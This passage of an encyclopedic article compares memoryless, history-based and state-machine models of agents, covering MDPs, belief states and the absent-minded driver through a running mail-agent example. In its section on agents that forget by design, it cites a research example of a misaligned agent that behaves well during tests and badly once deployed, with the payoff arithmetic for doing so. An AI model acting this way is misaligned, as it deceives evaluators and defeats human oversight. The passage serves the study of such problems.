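# Agent models without internal state, and what they miss in real software agents

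## What is internal state, and which models of an agent leave it out?

In computer science, an agent is anything that repeatedly takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs and language models that answer email are all agents in this sense. Researchers call the surroundings the environment, and what the agent receives from it at one step an observation (or "percept"). An agent's internal state is whatever it carries from one step to the next that can affect its later actions, such as a counter, a list of finished jobs, a file of notes or the activations inside a neural network.

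Programmers take internal state for granted because nearly every useful program has some, but much of the mathematics of agents leaves it out. The theory treats an agent as a function that assigns an action to each possible input, and theorists differ over what the input is. Some give the function only the latest observation, while others give it everything that has happened so far. A third group includes internal state in the model, along with the rule that changes it. This choice determines which tasks the modeled agent can do at all.

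For example, a small firm might use a mail agent, a program that handles its inbox. A customer asks for the invoice for order 118. The agent may receive an identical second message, either because the customer sent it again or because the mail server delivered it twice. The agent must send the invoice exactly once.

### The memoryless policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each input it accepts. Write $O$ for the set of possible observations and $A$ for the set of actions. A memoryless policy then has the type signature

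$$\pi : O \to A$$

or $\pi : O \to \Delta(A)$ if the agent may randomise, where $\Delta(A)$ stands for the probability distributions over $A$. A type signature states what goes into a function and what comes out. Nothing from the past goes into this one, so the model omits memory altogether.

In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge calls agents without internal state "purely reactive" and gives the example of a thermostat, which turns the heater on if the room is too cold and off otherwise. Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, in the 1987 textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, called them "tropistic", after the tropism that bends a plant toward the light.

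Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, models an agent's policy as a function from states to actions. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent sees the environment's state and acts, and the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the working assumption that the state should summarise everything the agent needs to choose good actions. Where that holds, the agent loses nothing by considering only the current state, because every MDP has an optimal policy of this kind. Standard software uses such policies too. Alexander, in *Private memory confers no advantage*, cites the policies in Stable Baselines3, a reinforcement learning package, as examples of memoryless agents.

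Often the agent sees only an observation that may not reveal the state. The model is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent may then need memory, recurrent networks, an estimate of the hidden state, or a policy that takes the history as input.

The mail agent faces a POMDP if it observes only the newest message, since the text of a request does not show whether the invoice has already gone out. When a request arrives twice, both copies are the same input, so a memoryless policy has to treat them alike. If it always sends, that customer gets two invoices, and if it never sends, nobody gets any. Choosing at random helps a little. An agent that sends with probability $p$ each time sends exactly one invoice for two arrivals with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most $1/2$, but it also fails some customers whose request arrives only once.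 More computing power inside $\pi$ would not help, because the input would still not show whether the invoice had been sent.

### The history-based policy

The history is the sequence of observations and of the agent's own actions up to now. With $H$ for the set of possible histories, a history-based policy has the signature

$$\pi : H \to \Delta(A).$$

This makes the mail agent easy to specify. When it receives a request for order 118, it sends the invoice if the history contains no record that it has already done so, and otherwise it does nothing.

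The more general theories of intelligent agents tend to use this form. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, chooses each action based on the whole history, and Alexander gives the agents in Shane Legg and Hutter's formal treatment of reinforcement learning as the typical case. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function $\lambda : H \to \Delta(A)$, where $H$ contains every finite sequence of action–observation pairs. They treat an agent and a history-based policy as the same thing and use one word for both. They say their definition captures how experience gives rise to behaviour, and they contrast it with mechanistic accounts of agency. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses the same definition.

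Authors differ slightly on what a history includes. Wooldridge's "standard agent" maps sequences of environment states to actions and leaves out the agent's own past actions. Alexander explains that this is harmless for a deterministic agent, which can recover its past actions by applying its rule again to its past observations. An agent that randomises cannot do this, so its history has to include its actions too. For example, a mail agent with the rule "send at the first request" needs only the list of messages. If it instead sent with probability 0.9 at each request, it could not tell from that list whether it had sent the invoice.

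A history-based policy takes every past observation as input, in order and unaltered, but the model has no term for the mechanism that records them. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* calls a function of this type a "transduction" and points out that it can't be implemented directly, because a real agent has access only to its current percepts and what it has remembered. Its example is a household program that stocks up on toilet paper when the price drops below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. This rule is easy to state as a function of the history, but a running program has to store some information about past prices. It can keep the last 20 prices, or it can keep a single running estimate of the average, which is easier to maintain but gives more weight to recent prices and so implements a slightly different rule. The signature $H \to A$ does not show that this choice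 exists.

### The state machine

To put the mechanism into the model, one gives the internal state a set of its own, $I$. Wooldridge's "agents with state" consist of two functions,

$$next : I \times P \to I \qquad\qquad action : I \to A,$$

where $P$ is the set of percepts, that is, observations. The agent starts in some state $i_0$. In each cycle it receives a percept $p$, replaces its state $i$ with $next(i, p)$, and performs the action that the function $action$ assigns to the new state. The function $next$ is the state-update function. Genesereth and Nilsson's word for agents that carry state was "hysteretic", from hysteresis, the physicists' term for a material whose response depends on its past.

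Here is the mail agent in Wooldridge's form, for a single order:

| Present state | Message received | Next state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | anything else | waiting | none |
| waiting | request for the invoice | due | send the invoice |
| due | anything | done | none |
| done | anything | done | none |

The state "due" is needed because $action$ takes only the internal state as input, so the state has to record that a request has just arrived. *Agents and Environments* uses a choice function that also takes the current percept, $command : S \times P \to C$, where $S$ is the set of internal states and $C$ the set of commands. Two states are then enough, "not sent" and "sent", which takes one bit per order. With either function, the agent can discard messages after reading them, and the state it stores for each order stays the same size, while the history grows for as long as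 the agent runs.

In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), an agent has a policy $\pi : M \to A$ and a memory update $U : M \times A \times \Omega \to M$, where $M$ is the set of memory states and $\Omega$ the set of observations. A purely history-based policy is a special case of this model, with an update that the theorist leaves implicit: it appends the latest entry to a list. The agent is therefore a state machine whose internal state is the whole list. Conversely, running a state machine's updates from the beginning turns it into a function of the history, which is the idea behind the theorems that equate the two kinds of agent.

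Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an agent function from an agent program. The agent function maps sequences of percepts to actions and is "an entirely abstract entity". The agent program has an internal state and runs on a particular machine. At each time step, the machine turns the current state and percept into a new state and an action. Every program determines an agent function, but the paper's theory of bounded agents starts from the fact that many agent functions have no program that produces the right action in time on a given machine.

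### Two meanings of "function"

Mathematical models easily leave out state, partly because mathematicians and software developers use the word "function" very differently. Alexander observes this difference and notes that theorists sometimes formalise the developer's kind of function as if it were the mathematician's. A mathematician's function is a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs, whereas a developer's is a piece of code that may read and write stored data while it runs.

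Suppose the mail agent has a function called `handle(message)`, which looks up the order number in a file. If the number is missing, the function sends the invoice, adds the number to the file and returns "sent". A second call with the same message returns "already sent". A mathematical function from messages to results can't do this, because it must give the same result for the same message. A model based only on the code's signature, $handle : O \to A$, leaves out the file and so describes a different program, which would either send the invoice both times or never send it.

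The repair is to put the stored data on both sides of the arrow:

$$handle : O \times I \to A \times I.$$

This is again a mathematical function. It is also the state machine written in one line, and Russell and Subramanian's machine with a fixed program has the same form.

Language-model agents are easy to misdescribe in the same way. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes such an agent, seen from the outside, as taking in a string of text and returning another. But the client software around the model keeps the conversation and sends it back with every call, so the real signature takes a string and a list of messages and returns a string and an updated list. The list is not always the true history. When it gets close to exceeding what the model can take in, supervising software shortens it, often by asking another language model for a summary. In a trial run of Waites's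 own version, the summariser reduced 3,404 tokens (fragments of words) to 541. From then on, the agent chose its words based on something shorter than its history, so a history-based policy with the full record as input would misdescribe it.

The ambiguity also gets into formulas. *NextMem* (2026), which is about memory for language-model agents, first models the agent as an MDP policy, $a = f(s)$, and then brings memory in by writing

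$$f(s) = \text{LLM} \circ \text{Decode}(s, M),$$

with $M$ for the contents of memory at that moment. $M$ appears on the right and not on the left. The same $s$ can lead to different actions as $M$ changes, so $f$ is a function of $s$ only in the programmer's sense. The notation does no harm to the engineering, but a reader who carried $a = f(s)$ off to prove something about these agents would be proving it about agents without memory. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) handles the same omission more openly. It models a program that searches for mathematics with an MDP-style policy, and a footnote grants that the agent can also have internal state (heuristics, intuitions, the weights of a neural network) "which we will not make explicit".

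### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

So far the mail agent has observed only the newest message. Now let it also see the "sent" folder at every step, so that each observation is a pair: the message, and the list of invoices that have gone out. The policy becomes

$$\pi(\text{request for 118}, \text{folder}) = \begin{cases}\text{send} & \text{if 118 is not in the folder}\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if it is.}\end{cases}$$

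This policy is memoryless because the agent carries nothing from one step to the next, and it does the job exactly. The record is in the environment, where the mail system writes it as a by-product of sending. The policy works only if the invoice appears in the folder before the agent reads the next request and nobody empties the folder in between.

Whether an agent is memoryless therefore depends on where the modeller draws its boundary and what they count as an observation. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) prove that certain observations, which they call artifacts, can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. They support the theory with experiments in which agents observe spatial paths. The "sent" folder similarly lets the mail agent check one list instead of searching the whole correspondence.

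Recent papers on language-model agents differ on whether memory is inside or outside the agent. *AtomMem* (2026) deliberately puts it in the environment, whose state consists of the external world and the memory store. The agent changes the store through its actions and sees only the stored contents that earlier actions, such as reads, have retrieved. Because reading and writing are actions like any others, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the agent to manage its memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) puts memory inside, with an internal memory space as one of five components of the agent system, and argues against viewing an agent only as a policy. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) extends a POMDP with a set of memory states, a rule for updating them and a probability distribution over the agent's initial memory.

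The same program could fit any of these descriptions, but they lead a designer to expect different things. A designer who treats the "sent" folder as part of the environment is ready for it to change for reasons unrelated to the agent, while one who treats it as part of the agent will more easily assume that only the agent changes it.

### The "environment spotlight"

Reinforcement learning researchers model agents in many different ways. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) attribute this to the "environment spotlight", a habit of concentrating on modelling environments and treating the agent as little more than the means of delivering a solution. The canonical mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP) or one of its near relatives, they write, but there is no clear equivalent for agents. Someone might name a learning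 algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state. They consider that a mistake, because Q-learning is one possible design for an agent, whereas the MDP covers a broad family of decision problems. Without a general model of agents, they argue, the field struggles even to define the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" agents, or to study generally how limited resources affect an agent.

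Wooldridge, and Russell and Subramanian, supplied general models of agents decades ago, and Abel was the first author of another in 2023. The 2024 paper largely grants this. It names the older work as something to build on and says that several recent proposals agree on many points. The field still lacks a convention and an account of which ingredients an agent cannot do without. The function from histories to actions seems a weak candidate for such an ingredient. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* notes that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The definition therefore fits a room as well as it fits the room's thermostat, and captures little that is specific to thermostats.

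Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that a formal theory of the agent is missing and look for its foundations in thermodynamics. They argue that an artificial agent gets its goals from the engineer who wrote its reward function, while an animal's rewards come from the needs of its body, which come from evolution. Evolution itself presupposes units that already maintain and copy themselves, so they start from a minimal self-maintaining system. In this system, one chemical process builds catalysts, another encloses them in a container, and each maintains the conditions that the other needs. By this standard, the mail agent has no agency of its own. Hamidi and Deacon say they offer a template, not a finished account. The template addresses where goals come from, but it doesn't cover what an agent stores between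 steps or fill the gap that a type signature would.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) comes much closer to what was called for in the 2024 paper. It defines canonical models of the environment, the agent and the two together, using tools from computational mechanics for finding the smallest summary of a process's past that predicts its future as well as possible. The agent model predicts actions from observations. Two histories count as the same state if the agent would behave identically after either, whatever it observed afterwards. The mail agent then has two states per order, one for histories in which no request has arrived yet and one for histories in which a request has arrived. If every observation includes an accurate "sent" folder, the two states merge into one, as they should for a memoryless policy.

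This is a serious candidate for a canonical model, and it derives the states from the agent's behaviour, so the modeller does not have to choose them. For the same reason, it does not distinguish between programs that behave alike. For example, a mail agent that keeps one bit per order has the same canonical model as one that sends the same replies but keeps every message it has received and rereads them all before each reply. The second agent stores more, takes longer to answer, and would expose more data if its disk were stolen.

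## When can an agent do well without memory?

An agent that sees the full state of an MDP can do as well without memory as with it. The exact result concerns an MDP with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that is memoryless, deterministic (it never randomises) and stationary (it uses the same rule at every step). No history-based policy does better from any starting state. Abel and colleagues cite Bellman (1957) and Blackwell (1962) for this theorem, and count it among the fundamental results the field gained by adopting the MDP.

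### Why the current state is enough

Write $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that $s'$ comes next. The proof rests on Bellman's equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ will turn out to be the most that any agent can expect from state $s$ onward.

First, the equation has exactly one solution. Substituting any guess at $V^*$ into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma d$, because each old guess appears only in an average multiplied by $\gamma$. Repeating the substitution therefore makes all guesses converge to the same function.

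Next, no policy beats $V^*$. Let $M$ be the largest amount by which the value of any history-based policy, including random ones, exceeds $V^*(s)$ after any history that ends in state $s$. After the agent takes one action, the value of the rest of its run can exceed $V^*$ by at most $M$, and $\gamma$ discounts that excess. So $M \le \gamma M$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $M$ can't be positive. This step needs the Markov assumption that the same $s$ and $a$ give the same expected reward and the same odds for the next state, whatever happened earlier. Knowing more of the past therefore doesn't help the agent.

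Finally, a memoryless policy achieves $V^*$. For each state $s$, let $\pi(s)$ be an action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation for $V^*$, with ties broken by a fixed rule. The value of this policy satisfies Bellman's equation with $\pi(s)$ in place of the maximum. So does $V^*$, because $\pi(s)$ attains the maximum. This equation also has only one solution, so the policy's value equals $V^*$.

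The mail agent gives a small example. Suppose it sees at every step whether the invoice for order 118 has gone out, and the customer asks for it at every step. The first copy earns 1, each further copy costs 1, and doing nothing earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best course after sending is to do nothing, so $V^*(\text{sent}) = 0$. Before sending,

$$V^*(\text{unsent}) = \max\{\,1 + 0.9 \times 0,\;\; 0 + 0.9\, V^*(\text{unsent})\,\} = 1,$$

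and sending attains the maximum. A complete log of the correspondence would not earn this agent a penny more.

### What the theorem takes for granted

If the agent can't see whether the invoice has gone out, it can't tell which of the two values of $V^*$ applies, so it has to remember what it did.

Memory also becomes useful if the transitions are not Markov. Suppose the mail provider suspends any account that sends in two consecutive steps, and the "sent" folder shows no times. The risk of sending then depends on whether the agent sent a message one step earlier, which it can't tell from the current message and folder. Rewards can also depend on earlier steps. If the firm rewards a second reply only when it addresses the customer in the same way as the first, the agent needs to know how the first one began. Some goals don't fit a sum of rewards. An agent maximizing its chance of earning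 at least 10 in total should take more risks when it is behind, so it needs to know its running total. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that Markov rewards cannot express risk-sensitive objectives.

When there is a deadline, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose the mail agent can send a holding reply, which takes an hour and earns 1, or a full reply, which takes two hours and earns 3. With two hours left in the day it should start a full reply, and with one hour left it should send a holding reply, even though the inbox looks the same. If the modeller includes the time in the state, the policy can still be memoryless. Otherwise, the agent has to keep track of the time in memory.

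The theorem also assumes that an agent can do any amount of computation in a single step. Suppose a customer asks at every step for a total that takes ten steps to work out, and all the figures are visible from the start. A memoryless program can never answer, because it can't keep a partial sum from one step to the next. A program with a scratchpad can do a tenth of the work in each step and answer at the tenth.

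Where these assumptions hold, a memoryless policy is enough for optimality, but an optimal agent may still use memory. If two closing phrases earn the same reward, an agent that alternates between them is optimal, and its choice depends on what it wrote last time. Learning also needs internal state. A Q-learning program updates a table of estimates as it runs, so its response to the same state can change over time, even if the policy it eventually learns is memoryless. An agent for a fully visible game may also contain a recurrent network, which carries activations from step to step.

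### When the agent cannot see the state

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan used a two-state example to measure how much reward an agent loses when it can't observe the state. Both states produce the same observation, and the agent has two actions, A and B. In the first state, A moves the environment to the second state and gives a reward of $R$, while B leaves the state unchanged and gives $-R$. In the second state, B moves the environment back to the first and gives $R$, while A leaves the state unchanged and gives $-R$. The agent should always switch states, but it can't tell from the observation which action does so.

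With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

| Policy | What the agent needs | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch | sight of the state | 10 |
| Alternate A and B | one bit of memory, or a clock | 10 or 8, depending on the first guess |
| Toss a fair coin each time | a source of randomness | 0 on average |
| Always take the same action | nothing | −8 at best |

All the gaps grow in proportion to $R$, so Singh and colleagues could state that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount. The size of the loss is partly a matter of units, since multiplying every reward by a thousand also multiplies every gap by a thousand. The order of the rows doesn't depend on units, though. The best deterministic memoryless policy comes close to the worst possible return, which is −10. Choosing actions by coin flip does much better, and a single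 bit of memory recovers nearly all of the lost return.

An optimal policy in an MDP is best from every state, but Singh and colleagues found that there need not be such a policy among memoryless ones when states are hidden. In their example, two starting points lead to different hidden states that look alike. Action A gains 100 in one of these states and loses 100 in the other, and B does the reverse. Any change to the policy that helps an agent from one starting point hurts it from the other, so no memoryless policy is best for both. More generally, changing the policy changes both what the agent does after an observation and how often each hidden state lies behind that observation. They therefore recommended judging memoryless policies by their average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting state in the environments they considered.

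Flipping a coin helps only because the agent lacks memory. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain why an agent with its full history gains nothing by randomising. Such an agent could make all its random choices before it starts, which is the same as picking one deterministic plan at random, and the average performance of several plans can't exceed that of the best one. They also prove that a memoryless agent with a clock, which may use a different rule at each step, never needs randomness. In the two-state example, such an agent can alternate.

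Hidden state also makes the best policy hard to find. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, report that algorithms can solve MDPs efficiently in theory, though large MDPs remain difficult in practice. Once $V^*$ is known, the Bellman equation lets the programmer choose the action for each state separately. With hidden state, the best action for one observation can depend on the actions chosen for others. Twenty observations and three actions allow $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, deterministic memoryless policies. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best one is NP-hard, as *Learning Policies with External Memory* recounts, so a method that was fast in every case would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

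Allowing randomness doesn't remove the difficulty. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves NP-hardness even for "blind" agents, which receive no observations and draw every action from one fixed distribution. Allowing unlimited memory can make the search even harder. No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy with unlimited memory can bring the chance of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that this question is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, when the amount of memory is fixed.

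These results concern the worst case. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and Loch and Singh often got good results by learning them with the Sarsa(λ) algorithm. But even the best memoryless policy can be useless. Kaelbling (1996) describes an agent that would take infinitely many steps on average to reach a printer under any deterministic memoryless policy.

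### Belief states

An agent that can't see the state can still work out how likely each state is. Its belief state $b$ gives every state $s$ the probability $b(s)$ that the environment is in $s$, given the whole history. After the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s', o \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s'', o \mid s, a)}.$$

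Suppose 5% of the mail agent's outgoing messages get lost. A customer who has the invoice asks again with probability 0.1, and one who doesn't asks again with probability 0.6. After sending, the agent believes with probability 0.95 that the invoice arrived. When a second request comes in, this falls to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.6} = 0.76,$$

and a third request brings it down to about 0.35. If a duplicate costs the firm 1 and a customer left without an invoice costs 2, an agent that has to decide now should resend when its belief is below $2/3$. It therefore holds back after the second request and resends after the third. One number has taken the place of the correspondence.

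The belief state $b$, which gives the probability of each state given the history, restores the Markov property. The expected reward of an action is $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$, and the probability of each next observation is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Both depend on the history only through $b$, and the next belief depends only on $b$, $a$ and $o$. The beliefs therefore form an MDP, and the argument from Bellman's equation applies to them. Sinha and Mahajan generalize this result by showing that an agent can act optimally using a summary of the history if the summary is sufficient to predict the next reward and its own next value. A belief state always meets both conditions. In an MDP the current state also meets them, so the theorem for MDPs is a special case.

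In the two-state example, an agent with no information about the state initially assigns probability one half to each. If it plays A, the environment ends up in the second state, whether it moved there or was there already. The agent therefore knows the state after one action, and its best policy from then on is to alternate.

The optimal policy takes only the current belief as input, so it is memoryless in the MDP of beliefs. But the program that runs it has to store and update the belief, which is internal state. The program also has to know $P$, as *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* points out, so an agent that is still learning how its environment works can't compute exact beliefs. Even if the program knows $P$, there may be infinitely many beliefs to plan for, and *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) notes that the optimal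 policy may be infinitely large. Designers therefore often choose a smaller summary of the agent's history to use instead.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists study agents without memory under the name "imperfect recall". An agent has imperfect recall if it can't tell apart two situations it reached through different experiences. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the best-known example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man plans his drive home from a bar. If he takes the first highway exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, with payoff 0. The second exit takes him home, with payoff 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with payoff 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

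A driver who remembers gets 4. Without memory, a plan always to exit yields 0 and a plan always to continue yields 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he expects

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is greatest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$.

Randomising helps here because the driver meets the same situation twice in one trip, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. They give Isbell's 1957 proof that randomising never helps otherwise. If the agent meets each situation at most once, its expected payoff is a straight-line function of each probability it chooses, so an extreme choice (always or never) is at least as good as any mixture. If it meets a situation twice, the expected payoff includes a $p^2$ term, where $p$ is the probability it chooses there, and the best $p$ can lie between 0 and 1. A clock makes randomness unnecessary because an agent that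 knows the time never meets the same situation twice.

### What should the driver believe at an exit?

Suppose the driver can't randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting has an expected payoff of 2, while his plan has a payoff of 1. His plan now looks wrong to him, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

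The problem persists if he can randomise. Under the plan with $p = 2/3$, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. If he believes with probability $3/5$ that he is at the first exit, and can pick a new $p$ for the rest of the trip, the best choice is $p = 1/3$, with an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.6 from the old plan. But a driver who accepts this reasoning will switch at the first exit on every trip and drive the whole way with $p = 1/3$, which earns him an average of 1. His calculation assumed that he had followed the old plan up to now, but a driver who always switches never follows it.

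A plan worth $4/3$ per trip gets a figure of 1.6 when the average is taken over exits, because this counts the longer trips twice. Trips that go past the first exit reach two exits and have an average payoff of 2, while trips that end at the first exit have a payoff of 0.

One could instead give each trip equal weight and divide that weight between the trip's exits. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this rule reasonable too, but show that it can lead an agent to accept a losing bet. In their example, a fair coin decides whether the agent will face a situation once or twice, and the agent can't tell the occasions apart. Under this rule, it assigns probability $1/2$ to facing the situation only once, so it accepts a bet that wins \$1.10 if that is true and loses \$1 otherwise. If someone offers the bet on every occasion, the agent loses \$2 half the time and wins \$1.10 the other half.

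Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view the driver controls only what he does at the present exit and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. Let $q$ be his probability of continuing there. As the wiki entry *absentminded driver* works out, raising $p$ at the present exit then changes his expected payoff at the rate

$$\frac{4 - 6q}{1 + q}.$$

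If $q$ is below $2/3$, he should continue with probability 1, and if it is above $2/3$, he should exit with probability 1. He is indifferent only at $q = 2/3$, so this is the only rule he can expect to follow at both exits without wanting to depart from it, and it is also the best plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also mention an approach described by Barton Lipman, in which the driver assumes that whatever rule he adopts now will also govern any later exit. Under that assumption, the only rule he has no wish to change is to exit with probability $5/9$.

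The argument continues. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, consider three destinations at two times, which makes six possibilities. Seeing an exit tells the driver that he has not already turned off onto the bad road, which rules out one of them. Updating on this and maximising gives

$$\max_p \; \frac{2(4p - 3p^2)}{1+p},$$

with the best $p$ at about 0.53. They argue that only this rule protects the driver from a series of bets that is certain to lose him money. The denominator has a strange effect, however. It grows with the chance that the driver sees a second exit, so the rule accepts a lower payoff per trip in return for fewer moments at which he sees an exit.

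| What the driver assumes at an exit | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| He controls only this exit (Aumann and colleagues) | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Seeing an exit is news (Milano and Perea) | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| His new rule will also apply later (Lipman's approach) | 4/9 | 1.19 |

A programmer who sets $p$ before a delivery robot leaves the depot can read the answer from the last column without a theory of what the robot should believe on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The dispute matters more for a program that can revise its own rule while running. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a program that computes the driver's strategy at each exit and then lets him erase it and install another. If the program outputs $2/3$, a driver who maximises expected payoff from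 that point on will sometimes erase it.

### Agents that forget by design

A designer can deliberately make an AI agent forget, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for doing so. A system that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learned about anyone unsuitable. A team whose members can't communicate behaves like a single agent that keeps forgetting what it saw. Someone testing an agent in simulation may not want it to know whether it is being tested or has been tested before.

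The testing case has the same structure as the drive home. In one of their examples, a misaligned agent gains 10 by acting badly once deployed, 1 by acting well, and 0 if it ever acts badly in a test. Their tester decides at random whether to run a test, but the arithmetic is simpler with a fixed number $n$. If the agent can't tell tests from deployment and acts well with probability $x$ each time, it expects

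$$x^n(10 - 9x).$$

With one test, the best $x$ is $5/9$. With two tests, it is about 0.74. With nine or more, the agent does best by always acting well. An agent that could count its tests would pass all of them, act badly once deployed, and collect 10.

Larger problems of this kind are as hard as maximising a general polynomial, because each repeated situation multiplies a probability by itself. Finding even an approximately optimal strategy is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for strategies that the agent can't improve by changing one action on one occasion, with everything else fixed. Aumann and colleagues take this view of the driver. Mathematically, the payoff has no upward slope in any permitted direction. Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the true optimum, finished on only 28% of 61 test problems. Methods that follow the slope scaled to trees with millions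 of nodes, and they found the optimum in the reported cases where Gurobi had established it. They aren't guaranteed to do so, and Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which such methods settle on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best.

A single agent never does worse with more memory if it can plan how to use it, because it can ignore what it remembers. This is not always true when there are other players. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) contains a game in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both players worse off.

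### Putting the past into the state

When an observation leaves out something that matters, the usual fix is to use the whole history $h$ as the state. The next history is $h$ with the latest action and observation added. Its probability and the expected reward depend only on $h$ and the action, so the process is an MDP. It has infinitely many states, but the argument from Bellman's equation still works if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and observations. The optimal policy is a memoryless function of the new state, so it is a history-based policy in terms of the original observations.

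Programmers often keep only the last few observations, a method that reinforcement learning researchers call frame stacking. A few video frames can show a ball's direction, which a single frame can't. Sinha and Mahajan use such windows as their example of a summary that can fail the test for losing nothing. A mail agent that sees only the last four messages will send a second invoice if five other messages arrive between the original request and its duplicate.

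Keeping the full history as the state avoids this error but makes learning harder. With only two observations and two actions, there are $2^{39}$ possible histories by the twentieth observation, or about 550 billion. The history gets longer at every step, so a program that learns a separate value for each state never sees the same state twice in a run and has no repeat visits to learn from. It has to treat some histories as alike, but the definition of the state doesn't specify which ones.

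A modeller can make the mail agent memoryless by counting its file of invoice numbers as part of the state, as with the "sent" folder, and can do the same for any program. The theorem for MDPs then applies to the enlarged state, but the file must still be stored on a disk and updated correctly after each message. If an administrator restores the disk from last week's backup, the agent's policy will still be optimal for the state it observes, but the agent will resend this week's invoices to any customer who asks again.

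## Can private memory make an agent do anything that a function of its history cannot?

Private memory is internal state that the environment can neither read nor change. For every agent with private memory, some function of the history behaves identically. This is easiest to see when the agent is deterministic. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible histories in every environment, and observes that every agent with state has an equivalent "standard agent", which is a function of the history.

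The function works out the state by replaying the updates. Given the observations $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it starts from the agent's initial state $i_0$, computes

$$i_1 = next(i_0, p_1), \quad i_2 = next(i_1, p_2), \quad \dots, \quad i_n = next(i_{n-1}, p_n),$$

and returns $action(i_n)$. At the next step it starts again from $i_0$. Suppose the mail agent has received an unrelated message and then two requests for the invoice. Replaying its table takes it through "waiting", "due" and "done", so it does nothing about the second request. It never stored the word "done", but the messages and the update rule were enough to recover it. The price is repeated work. Over 1,000 messages, the state machine makes 1,000 updates and the function makes 500,500.

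### Memory written at random

Replay fails if the agent writes its memory at random, because a second toss of the same coin may come out differently. Suppose the mail agent tosses a fair coin before its first reply and privately notes "style 1" or "style 2", which it then keeps to. In style 1, each reply has a formal greeting (action $a$) with probability 0.9. In style 2, the probability is 0.1. All other greetings are informal (action $b$). Then

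$$P(a) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5,$$
$$P(aa) = 0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41.$$

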